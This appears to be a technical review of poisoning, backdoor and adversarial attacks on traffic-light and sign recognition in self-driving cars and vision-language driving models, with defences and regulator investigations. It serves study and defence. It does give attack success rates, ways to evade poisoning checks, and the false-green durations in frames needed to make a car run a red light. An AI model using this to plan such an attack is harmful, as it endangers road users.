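Many methods for finding corrupt labels use the trained model's features, the numbers it computes to describe each image. Dey and Islam (2026) show in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that these methods can fail because a model trained on false labels learns to describe the mislabelled images as if the labels were right.

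One check, tested on a FLIP backdoor that made a model classify dogs as cats, compared each image's label with those of the most similar images. Its score was how often it rated a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The check scored 54.6% using the poisoned model's own features and 96.7% using features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on the labels.

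A second check compared each image with the average features of every class. The researchers deleted the images whose labels fitted badly, about 6% of the dataset, and retrained the model:

| Intended error | Success before the check | Success after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Truck classified as deer | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car classified as truck | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat classified as dog | 94.4% | 24.4% |
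| Dog classified as cat | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The check removed the backdoor between two classes that look very different, but left about a quarter of the backdoor's effect between similar ones. Red and green lights share a housing and background, so they differ less than a dog and a cat do, and the check may work poorly on them. The study used only CIFAR-10, whose classes DINOv2 already separates well.

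An attacker who knows about the check can also avoid it. When Dey and Islam chose false labels that would pass as normal, the check found only 1.4% of them. But limiting the labels in this way weakened the backdoor, which then succeeded in about 14% to 24% of cases after various checks.

Traffic lights may allow a simpler check, because a label that swaps red and green contradicts the pixels. A developer could use a hand-written colour rule, like the one in *AnchorReasoning*, to flag suspicious labels for a person to review. The rule would not flag the billboards, because their labels are correct.

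In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) trained a small network to detect poisoned images of road signs. The attack they studied adds a faint pattern to the images in each class of sign. The pattern is so easy to learn that a model relies on it instead of learning the sign. At the strongest setting, the attack reduced accuracy on ordinary German signs from 99.90% to 10.6%.

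The detector correctly classified more than 99% of images as clean or poisoned, but the test was easy because the detector had trained on examples of the same attack and the poisoned images in each class of sign shared one pattern. The result does not show that the detector would recognise an unfamiliar attack. The attack is also fragile, since the model's accuracy was back above 90% when only 95% of the training images were poisoned.

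Detection was much less successful against the laser-spot backdoor. Xu and colleagues tried one method that found 10% of the poisoned training images and another that found 8%. A third method, which checks images while the model is in use, caught 37% of those with the trigger. When areas that looked like laser spots were removed, the attack still succeeded more than 48% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary signs fell by 14%.

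### The access an attacker needs

| Method | Access before or during training | Action on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Control of most labels in the chosen class | None |
| Backdoor in altered images | A way to add images and labels to the dataset | Show the trigger |
| Backdoor made only from labels | Control of some labels and knowledge of the images | Show the trigger |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model | A public model that the developer reuses | Show the trigger |
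| False association in the scene | Billboards where the developer collects data | Change the pictures |

Different people could have this access. Jiang and colleagues imagine a dishonest data seller, while Jha and colleagues consider paid online workers who label images. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) gives the example of an employee at a data provider who can edit labels but not images. If cars train a shared model with their own data, the attacker could be a car owner. *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) studies this risk for a model that judges whether a road is slippery.

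A downloaded model can carry a backdoor even if the developer's own data are clean. In *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), the attacker hides a backdoor in a model trained on German signs and waits for a developer to adapt it to American signs. The backdoor worked in 67.1% of cases when the attacker had only one image of the target sign, and in every case when the attacker had several.

These studies provide little information about how carmakers guard their data. Patel and colleagues describe labelling by human experts as common in the industry, while Hapuarachchi and colleagues assume that developers may use images from untrusted sources such as the internet. None of the experiments tested a carmaker's own dataset or safeguards, so the success rates apply only after an attacker has gained access.

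*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain and describes detection and repair as still difficult. Dahme proposes computing a digital fingerprint of every data file and label and signing the results, so that nobody could edit a finished dataset unnoticed. This would not catch a label that was already false when the developer signed it, or help against the billboards, because those images and labels are genuine.

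## What happens on the road when a signal is misread?

When a car misreads a signal as green, its driving software receives the same label it would for a real green light, whether the cause is a laser, a corrupted dataset or a simple mistake. The danger depends on the car's speed, its distance from the stop line and how long the wrong label lasts.

For a red light, planning software typically aims for a speed of zero at the stop line. If the car is travelling at speed v and the line is a distance d away, it needs a steady deceleration of

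a = v² ÷ 2d.

When the car's software labels a signal red, it sets a stopping target at the stop line and keeps adjusting the brakes as the car approaches. If the label changes to green, the software removes that target. The car then keeps its speed, or releases the brakes if it was already slowing, unless it has another reason to stop, such as a vehicle in its path.

In simulations by Yan and colleagues, Apollo began to brake or move less than half a second after it recognised a sudden change in the traffic light. The examples in this section assume a half-second delay.

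### How long a false green must last

At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 13.9 metres every second, so it travels 6.9 metres before it starts to brake. A hard stop on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes another 13.8 metres:

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres.

A car that misreads a red light as green can stop in time only if it detects the red before it is 20.7 metres from the line.

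Cars don't normally brake that hard for a red light. At a gentler 2.5 m/s², the same stop takes 45.5 metres, including the delay. That is 24.8 metres longer than the hard stop, a distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. A false green that begins just as the car should start braking gently must therefore last more than 1.8 seconds to make the car cross the line. If it lasts one second, the car travels 13.9 metres in that time and can still stop, but it has to brake at 3.9 m/s² instead of 2.5.

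The car has less time to spare if the light has just turned red or just come into view. The table assumes that the car is still travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when the false green begins, and that its camera records 30 frames per second.

| Distance from the line when the false green begins | Longest false green that leaves room to stop | Number of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 2.8 seconds | 85 |
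| 50 metres | 2.1 seconds | 63 |
| 40 metres | 1.4 seconds | 42 |
| 30 metres | 0.7 seconds | 20 |
| 25 metres | 0.3 seconds | 9 |

One false frame delays braking by less than half a metre, so an attack usually has to mislead the model in many frames in a row. A per-frame success rate doesn't show whether an attack can do this. The infrared attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, for example, produced a false green in 86% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of 20 false greens in a row would be only about 5%. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real chance may be much higher. The car may also fail to stop if the model reports red only occasionally.

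Stopping distance depends on speed and grip. At 20 kilometres per hour, the highest speed in Yan and colleagues' driving tests, a car needs 5 metres to stop. On a wet road that halves the available braking, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs 34.5 metres.

### Entering the junction on a false green

If the correct red returns too late, braking still reduces the car's speed, but the car stops inside the junction:

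| Distance from the line when the correct red returns | Speed at the line | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 11 km/h | 0.7 metres past the line |
| 15 metres | 32 km/h | 5.7 metres past the line |
| 10 metres | 44 km/h | 10.7 metres past the line |
| 5 metres | 50 km/h | 15.7 metres past the line |

Yan and colleagues say a typical four-lane urban road is 20 metres wide. A car that recognises the red light 10 metres before the line could therefore stop about halfway across, in the path of the cross traffic.

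A false green can also affect a car that is already slowing down. Suppose the car is 10 metres from the line, travelling at 25 kilometres per hour, or 6.9 metres per second. If the false green makes it hold that speed for one second, it has 3.1 metres left but needs 3.4 metres to stop, so it stops about 0.3 metres over the line.

Briefly mistaking red for green does less harm when the car is waiting at the line, because it starts from rest. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then brakes hard, it moves about 5 metres. If the error lasts longer, the car could enter the cross traffic at low speed.

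When a car mistakes a red light for green, its other safety functions still work. Lidar, radar or the cameras may detect a crossing vehicle, and the planning software can brake for it. This helps only if the car detects the other vehicle in time, which is difficult when a building or lorry blocks the view. The other driver has a green light and may not expect anyone to cross.

### Stopping for a false red

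A false red is less likely to send a car into cross traffic, but it can cause a rear-end collision. The closer the car is to the stop line when the false red begins, the harder it has to brake. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car 60 metres from the line can stop by braking gently, at 1.8 m/s². At 30 metres it needs 4.2 m/s², and at 21 metres it needs almost the full 7 m/s².

The driver behind sees a green light and has no reason to expect the car in front to stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, one second (13.9 metres) apart. The car in front brakes at 7 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 35 kilometres per hour. With a two-second gap, it would stop in time.

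A brief false red is less serious. Half a second of hard braking slows the car from 50 to 37 kilometres per hour, and the car can then speed up again. If the false red begins when the car is too close to stop, the safest response is to keep going, since the light is really green. A car that brakes anyway may stop in the middle of the junction.

A car that keeps detecting a false red light can also block the road. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two driverless taxis at a junction and finally called the police. Whatever the cause, the case shows how hard it is to clear a blocked lane when no driver can overrule the software.

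An attacker has more ways to stop a car than to make it run a red light, which requires a false green. Yan and colleagues point out that a false yellow, or a light that appears to be off, may also stop a car at a green signal. Hiding the signal may make a cautious car slow down.

### Flickering between red and green

A label that switches rapidly between red and green combines both dangers. In the closed-site test by Pavlitska and colleagues, the car stopped past the line after the label flickered in this way.

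If the label is red half the time, the car brakes half the time, so its average deceleration falls from 7 to 3.5 m/s². The braking distance from 50 kilometres per hour doubles from 13.8 to 27.6 metres. A car that begins to respond 20.7 metres from the line, the last point at which full braking would stop it in time, stops about 13.8 metres past the line. Real brakes also take time to build up pressure, so a fast flicker could make the distance even longer.

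The car's behaviour is also hard for the driver behind to interpret, because the brake lights go on and off while the car keeps moving. Apollo's reviser wouldn't necessarily stop the flicker between red and green, because it leaves definite reds and greens unchanged.

### The simulator replay

Yan and colleagues could not find a production self-driving car to test, so they studied the effect of false colours on driving in the LGSVL simulator. They replayed the best results from their earlier laser experiments as the colour of a virtual traffic light, with Apollo driving the virtual car.

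In some cases, the car ran a red light and collided with other traffic. In others, it braked suddenly and stopped in the middle of the junction, where another car could have hit it from behind. The researchers do not report how many times they ran the simulation or how often each outcome occurred.

The replay shows that Apollo's planning software can act on a false colour without another part of the system preventing the error. It doesn't show how likely a crash would be, because the researchers chose the longest and most convincing false colours. The virtual light itself changed colour, so the replay didn't test the laser or the camera again and doesn't change the attack success rates from the road tests.

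### Tesla's red-light cases

Cars under software control also run red lights when there is no known attack. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise at all times.

NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.88 million cars and lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The most commonly reported violations were running red lights and entering oncoming lanes.

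Up to 25 of the reports concern red lights. Six are crash reports in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. Four of these crashes caused injuries. The other 19 reports, which are complaints and a media report, allege that the car failed to stop fully, stay stopped, or detect and display the correct state of the signal.

Only the last of these allegations directly describes a misread signal, and NHTSA does not count it separately. A car can run a red light even when its software recognises the colour correctly, because it may follow the signal for another lane or plan the wrong manoeuvre.

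In at least some of the crashes, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive into the junction. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article, says this led investigators to suspect a planning error rather than a failure to recognise the light. NHTSA's opening document doesn't include that conclusion. A car could also move off because its software had started to report green, or because a light for another lane had changed.

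Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA believed the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address it there. The repetition suggests that something about the junction contributed, such as its layout, its signals or the car's map data, but NHTSA does not name a cause.

By 3 December 2025, the number of reports had grown to 80. NHTSA counts 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports in its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Some may describe the same incident.

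Under the letter, Tesla must provide a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must include how the system classified the signals, whether it was right, whether its reading conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. This information could distinguish a misread colour from a planning error. The fault was in the planning if the software reported red and still planned to go, and in the recognition if it reported green for a red light in the car's own lane.

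Tesla asked for more time because 8,313 records still needed manual review, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for that part of the request to 23 February. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), NHTSA and Tesla also met several times about the violations.

As of 2 September 2026, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina. News coverage from October to early December shows no upgrade or closure.

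NHTSA has upgraded a different investigation of FSD, which concerns glare, fog and other conditions that impair the cameras. That investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* lists the red-light reports as a separate investigation, so the upgrade does not apply to them.

### Railway crossings and stop signs

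NHTSA's red-light investigation also covers violations at railway crossings. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that approached a crossing at about 14 kilometres per hour in August 2026 while the warning lights flashed. The driver's video shows the car slowing down but continuing towards the track as a train approached, until the driver braked. The software may have missed the lights, or detected them and failed to respond properly.

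Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirmed driver assistance was on during a fatal crash in New Jersey. That alone doesn't show whether the system failed to recognise the stop sign or recognised it and did not stop.

### Driverless taxis

The most relevant recall of driverless taxis involved flashing red lights on school buses. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled 3,067 vehicles. Officials in Texas had reported that its vehicles illegally passed school buses at least 19 times, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

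NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's taxis stopped or began to stop for a bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The taxis had responded correctly at first, and the report does not describe the problem as a colour error. Waymo fixed the problem with a software update.

A second recall, in November 2026, shows that a car can read the colour correctly and still do the wrong thing. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo's taxis had trouble at junctions where police officers or city workers direct traffic by hand. There, a driver may have to stop at a green light or go through a red one.

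Neither recall concerns a driverless taxi that ran an ordinary red light. Crash records that mention only a taxi and a red light can also mislead. In a 2023 San Francisco crash, described in The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*, a human driver ran the red light and hit a Waymo that had entered the intersection on green.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

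In its opening document on Tesla, NHTSA does not attribute any of the violations to an attacker. The Waymo recalls also provide no evidence of a deliberate colour attack on a public road. But nobody compiled these records to look for attacks, and some would be hard to recognise afterwards.

A laser or an infrared lamp leaves no mark on the signal. If the car stores only the reported colour, its log looks the same after an attack as after an ordinary error. Stored camera images might reveal an attack by showing a coloured stripe, two lit lamps or a magenta glow. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for video and other imagery as well as data logs, which could make such a check possible.

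Images would be less helpful if an attacker had swapped the labels during training. They would show a normal red light that the model classified as green, so investigators would have to examine the model and its training data.

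## Do the attacks work on production cars and on newer driving models?

Researchers mostly attack open models such as YOLO and open driving systems such as Apollo, but carmakers keep their recognition software secret. To fool a production car, an attacker usually has to compute the attack on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the unknown model in the car. When it does, researchers say the attack transfers.

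Several things can prevent an attack from working on a production car. Two networks that do the same job may rely on different details of an image, so a pattern computed for one may have no effect on the other. The laser tests by Yan and colleagues showed that the camera also affects the result. A production car also records many frames as it approaches a sign, and its software may keep a sign in memory once it has recognised it.

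### Hiding signs from four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving, even though the researchers didn't know how the car's model worked. Two later studies each tested one vehicle, so they didn't show whether other cars would make the same mistakes.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars. They list five candidates (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used.

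Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. All three had already transferred between research models. The attacks' creators had not released their code but gave advice, which Wang and colleagues used to rebuild the attacks. They computed two versions of each, one on YOLOv5 and one on Faster R-CNN.

The cars drove past each sign three times at 8 kilometres per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. These cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign.

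Cars 1 and 2 could recognise stop signs, and cars 2, 3 and 4 could recognise speed limits. Six sets of stickers for each of these five pairings of car and sign gave the researchers 30 combinations to test. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
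| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 versions | 1 of 2 versions | 0 of 6 combinations |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 versions | 1 of 2 versions | 0 of 6 combinations |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 versions | 0 of 2 versions | 0 of 6 combinations |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. The published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled a commercial vehicle in its own paper, but it failed against all four cars. One of the two successes used a version of RP2, which had the lowest published rate.

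Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that succeeds a third of the time would fail all three runs in about 30% of such tests. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

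### How a car's memory changes the result

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still behaved as if the sign were there in every run, even after 60 seconds, but Car 1 never did. Ordinary frame-to-frame tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, so the three cars seem to store the sign's location until they have passed it.

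To hide a sign from a car with this memory, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. An attack that invents a sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works in each stretch with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

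chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

If x is 50% and there are five stretches, the chance of hiding a sign is 3.1% and the chance of inventing one is 96.9%. The usual attack success rate, averaged over frames, would be 50% in both cases.

The researchers' full formula lets x vary with distance. They applied it to white-box versions of the three attacks, using printed stop signs that they recorded outdoors from up to 30 metres away:

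| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that stores detected signs in memory would almost certainly store this one at the closer range.

These estimates assume that the stretches are independent, which they probably aren't, so the real chance of hiding a sign could be higher. Memory can't fully explain the results on the four cars. Car 1 resisted every attack without a lasting memory of stop signs, and car 2 was the only car that any attack fooled, even though it had such a memory. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably mattered too.

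A later test fits the prediction that inventing a sign is easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but are recognised by detectors as road signs. They drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign.

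Memory may have helped, but these pictures also transferred unusually well. On stored images, the false stop signs fooled eight open detectors 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for false signs made with SIB.

Ma and colleagues also tested how much the false stop signs depended on colour by removing one feature at a time from the description they gave the image generator. The pictures fooled detectors 82% of the time without the word "STOP", 69% without the colour and 62% without the shape. People, by contrast, relied most on the word. The comparison used only three pictures for each description, but it suggests that colour matters to detectors even for a sign with a distinctive shape.

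### Why signs do not settle the case of traffic lights

Neither of these studies tested a traffic light, and their results don't show how a production car would respond to a false green. A car can safely keep its first reading of a sign until it passes the sign, but a traffic light changes, so the car must keep updating its reading. Reading the light correctly as red from 50 metres away therefore doesn't protect the car from a false green at 30 metres.

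A red-to-green attack also changes an object's label rather than hiding the object or creating a fake one, and Wang and colleagues left such attacks for later work. They point out that the outcome would depend on how the car handles conflicting readings. The attacker has to mislead the car from far away if it keeps its first reading of a sign, or near the sign if it uses the latest one. A car normally has to replace its old reading of a traffic light with a new, confident one, so the attack can begin late as long as the false green lasts through the braking distance.

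Maps did not affect the tests on the four cars, because no map contains a temporary sign on the roof of a car park. On the road, a car could use a map to detect a light that does not exist, as the ATLAS research car did, but not to detect a false colour on a real light.

A Tesla Model 3 treated a fake red light made with infrared LEDs as genuine, but that test did not change the colour of a real traffic light. Neither the 6.7% success rate on signs nor the hidden stop sign shows whether production cars are vulnerable to red-to-green attacks.

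### Models that combine vision and language

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of numbers, and a language model processes these numbers together with the input text. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures and can then fine-tune them, or train them further, on a narrower task such as reading road signs.

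This broad training may make the models harder to fool. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, fine-tuned six vision-language models on German road signs and tested them on stored images with computed shadows across the signs. None of the models had seen such shadows in training. An earlier version of the paper had the title *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*. These are the results for two conventional networks and three of the six:

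| Model | Type | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on shadowed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 classifier | Conventional | 94.9% | 55.8% |
| ViT-small | Conventional | 96.2% | 23.1% |
| MobileVLM | Vision-language | 88.2% | 79.6% |
| NVILA-8B | Vision-language | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-7B | Vision-language | 95.9% | 80.1% |

All six vision-language models lost between 8.6 and 15.8 percentage points of accuracy on signs, while the two conventional networks lost 39 and 73. This advantage is large, but the paper's abstract and introduction overstate it. The abstract gives an average loss of under 8%, but that figure also covers lane-keeping and vehicle detection. The introduction puts NVILA's accuracy under attack at about 98%, but the detailed results give 86.0%, or 91.1% for a version also trained on the other two tasks.

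The models needed fine-tuning, because before it the best of the six recognised only 31% of the ordinary signs. Some are also too slow for driving. LLaVA-7B took 0.85 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 12 metres in that time. NVILA took 0.08 seconds on the same kind of processor, but a car's own computer is much less powerful.

A shadow mainly darkens part of a sign, so this test provides little evidence about false colours. It also measured how well the models handled an unfamiliar attack, which is easier than withstanding one that an attacker has computed for them.

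### Coloured light against vision-language models

In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried that harder test with coloured light. They attacked four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image and whose vision encoder is often used in larger models. A search program added a half-transparent coloured triangle to each of 300 photographs of everyday scenes, then adjusted the triangle's position, size, shape and colour until the model chose the wrong label.

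| Model | Original images | Computed shadow | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 84% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 82% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 95% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 79% | 11% |

The figures are the share of images that the model labelled correctly. The shadows lowered accuracy modestly, much as they did for the vision-language models that read road signs. The coloured triangles lowered it far more, so resistance to shadows is weak evidence of resistance to coloured light.

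The test doesn't isolate the effect of colour, because the program also chose the triangle's shape and position. A half-transparent triangle on a stored image can darken a bright surface, which real light can't do.

Zhao and colleagues then projected coloured triangles onto household objects and filmed them for a few seconds. Some models made mistakes, but OpenAI CLIP, the most vulnerable model on stored images, was among the more resistant to the projected light. As with the lasers, the ranking from stored images did not hold in front of a real camera. None of these tests involved driving, road signs or traffic lights.

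### Transfer between driving models

If carmakers used different vision-language models, an attacker might need a separate attack for each. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack made for one model works on others, using three open driving models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in the CARLA simulator. They computed adversarial patches for each model and showed them on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing or on a billboard beside a motorway. The bus shelter patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and the billboard patch was meant to make it recommend steering towards a barrier.

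At the crossing, the patches succeeded 72% to 84% of the time against the models they were made for and 58% to 72% of the time against the others:

| Patch computed for | Success against Dolphins | Success against OmniDrive | Success against LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The researchers define the transfer rate as a patch's success rate against another model divided by its success rate against the model it was made for, and they report transfer rates of 73% to 91%. The 85% listed for the LeapVAD patch against OmniDrive doesn't fit this definition. The patch had a success rate of 72.1% against OmniDrive and 71.7% against LeapVAD, which gives a transfer rate of 101%.

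The effect also lasted, with patches made for another model producing the intended error in 65% to 79% of the frames sampled at the crossing. A check for brief, isolated errors would therefore miss much of it. Combining the answers of several models lowered the success rate by only 8 to 15 percentage points.

Transfer was much more successful here than on the four production cars. One reason may be that the driving models have similar vision encoders, and Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to that component. In the simulator, the attacker also doesn't have to deal with printing, daylight or an unfamiliar camera. The patches did not target colour, so the test shows that an error can transfer between driving models but doesn't show whether a false green would.

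### Teaching a small model with descriptions

A slow vision-language model can still help a fast one during training. Passing on what a large model has learned to a smaller one is called distillation. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, present a form of it called LAMDA, which uses the large model's descriptions of signs:

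1. A vision-language model describes each kind of sign in a sentence, such as a red sign with a white bar.
2. A text encoder turns the descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers.
3. The small model trains on ordinary images. Besides learning the correct label, it learns to produce numbers close to those of the matching description, and to treat signs with similar names as related.

The car needs only the small model, which runs as fast as before. On stored images, LAMDA was the only one of ten defences tested that improved accuracy for all four networks, on both German and American signs, and against all three attacks tested (shadows, patches of light and printed stickers).

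The gains varied widely. On shadowed German signs, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points for one network, from 61.4% to 73.9%, and by 3.3 points for another. On American signs under false light, the largest gain was 13.2 points, from 42.3% to 55.5%, so that network still misread almost half of them. The content of the descriptions seems to matter, because when the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text, accuracy on shadowed signs fell by 6.4 points instead of rising.

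The researchers stuck printed strips on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances, all less than 5 metres. The four networks gave 6 correct answers out of 16 with ordinary training and 12 with LAMDA. This is encouraging, but the 16 answers came from only four viewing distances.

All the computed attacks on stored images targeted networks other than the one LAMDA was protecting, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows the protected model. LAMDA may also work better for signs than for traffic lights, because descriptions of two signs can differ in shape, symbol and text, while descriptions of a red and a green light might differ only in the colour and position of the lit lamp.

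### Models that output a path

Some driving models, such as vision-language-action models, take in camera images and output the path the car should follow, without outputting the state of a traffic light. The light's colour affects the path only through the model's internal numbers. The model learns by imitating recorded human driving, so if the driver stopped at a red light, it learns to predict a path that stops there.

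Such a model doesn't output a label for the traffic light's colour, so a red-to-green attack succeeds if it makes the path cross the stop line. Without that label, a safety check can't compare the path with a reported red light.

In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) added this missing information during training. Their basic model predicts the next five seconds of driving from five images from the last half-second and the car's recent motion and route. They reserved one place in the model's internal data for the traffic light and another for the stop line. A small added network is trained to predict from these places whether a light applies to the car, whether it is red or green, and where the stop line is. The correct answers come from an existing recognition system, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

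The researchers also weighted rare events more heavily during training. Hard braking occurs in only about 1.5% of the recorded frames and starting from rest in about 2.8%, so a model can score well on average while handling both badly.

| Model | Predicted path crosses the line at red | Predicted false stop at green | Speed error at the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.82 m/s |
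| With traffic-light and stop-line training | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.77 m/s |
| With that training and extra weight on rare events | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 m/s |

The first column counts frames in which the predicted path crossed the stop line but the human driver stayed behind it. The second counts frames in which the model predicted a near-stop but the driver kept going. The full model made slightly fewer dangerous errors at red (6.8% instead of 7.3%) but more unnecessary stops at green (3.9% instead of 3.2%). The researchers give no margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much of either difference is due to chance.

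These figures come from ordinary driving without attacks. The test also used recorded drives, so a bad prediction never moved a car or changed its next camera images. A rate of 6.8% therefore doesn't mean that a car would run 6.8% of red lights.

The added network agreed with the existing recognition system on the light's colour 93.7% of the time. But that system can be wrong, and Sudhakar and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't prove the model uses the colour when it plans the path. An attack might therefore change only the planned path or only the reported colour, so a test of such a model would have to measure both.

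*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that produces written reasoning as well as a path. In simulated driving, realistic changes to the input altered the reasoning in up to 89% of attempts and the path in up to 72%, and collisions became more common. These results don't show how often the reasoning and the path disagreed or how the model would respond to a false green.

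## Can training or image repair make a model withstand colour changes?

LAMDA makes a small model more robust without training it on altered images. A more direct defence is to train the model on altered images with the correct labels. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and repair each image before the model classifies it.

### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the average loss low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

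minimum over w of the average of [maximum over φ in Φ of L(f(T(x, φ)), y)].

Here w are the weights of the model f, x is an image and y is its correct label. T(x, φ) is the image after a change φ, Φ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss. Finding the maximum inside the brackets is the attack, often done by projected gradient descent, and finding the minimum outside them is the training. The worst change depends on the current weights, so the program attacks each batch of images using the weights as adjusted after the previous batch.

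Training against all these attacks is slow. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues needed about three days on 64 data-centre processors to train one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Colour augmentation takes much less computation because it chooses colour changes at random instead of searching for the one that maximises the model's error. The program shifts the hue, saturation or brightness of each training image by a random amount and keeps the label. How much protection is lost depends on the kind of change. An attacker who can alter thousands of pixel values separately has far more combinations than random draws can cover, but a uniform hue shift is a single number, so a few hundred draws cover its range quite well.

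With either method, the model learns to resist the changes in Φ and may remain weak against others. Hsiung and colleagues compared three networks on ImageNet:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under hue attack | Accuracy under hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 21.1% |
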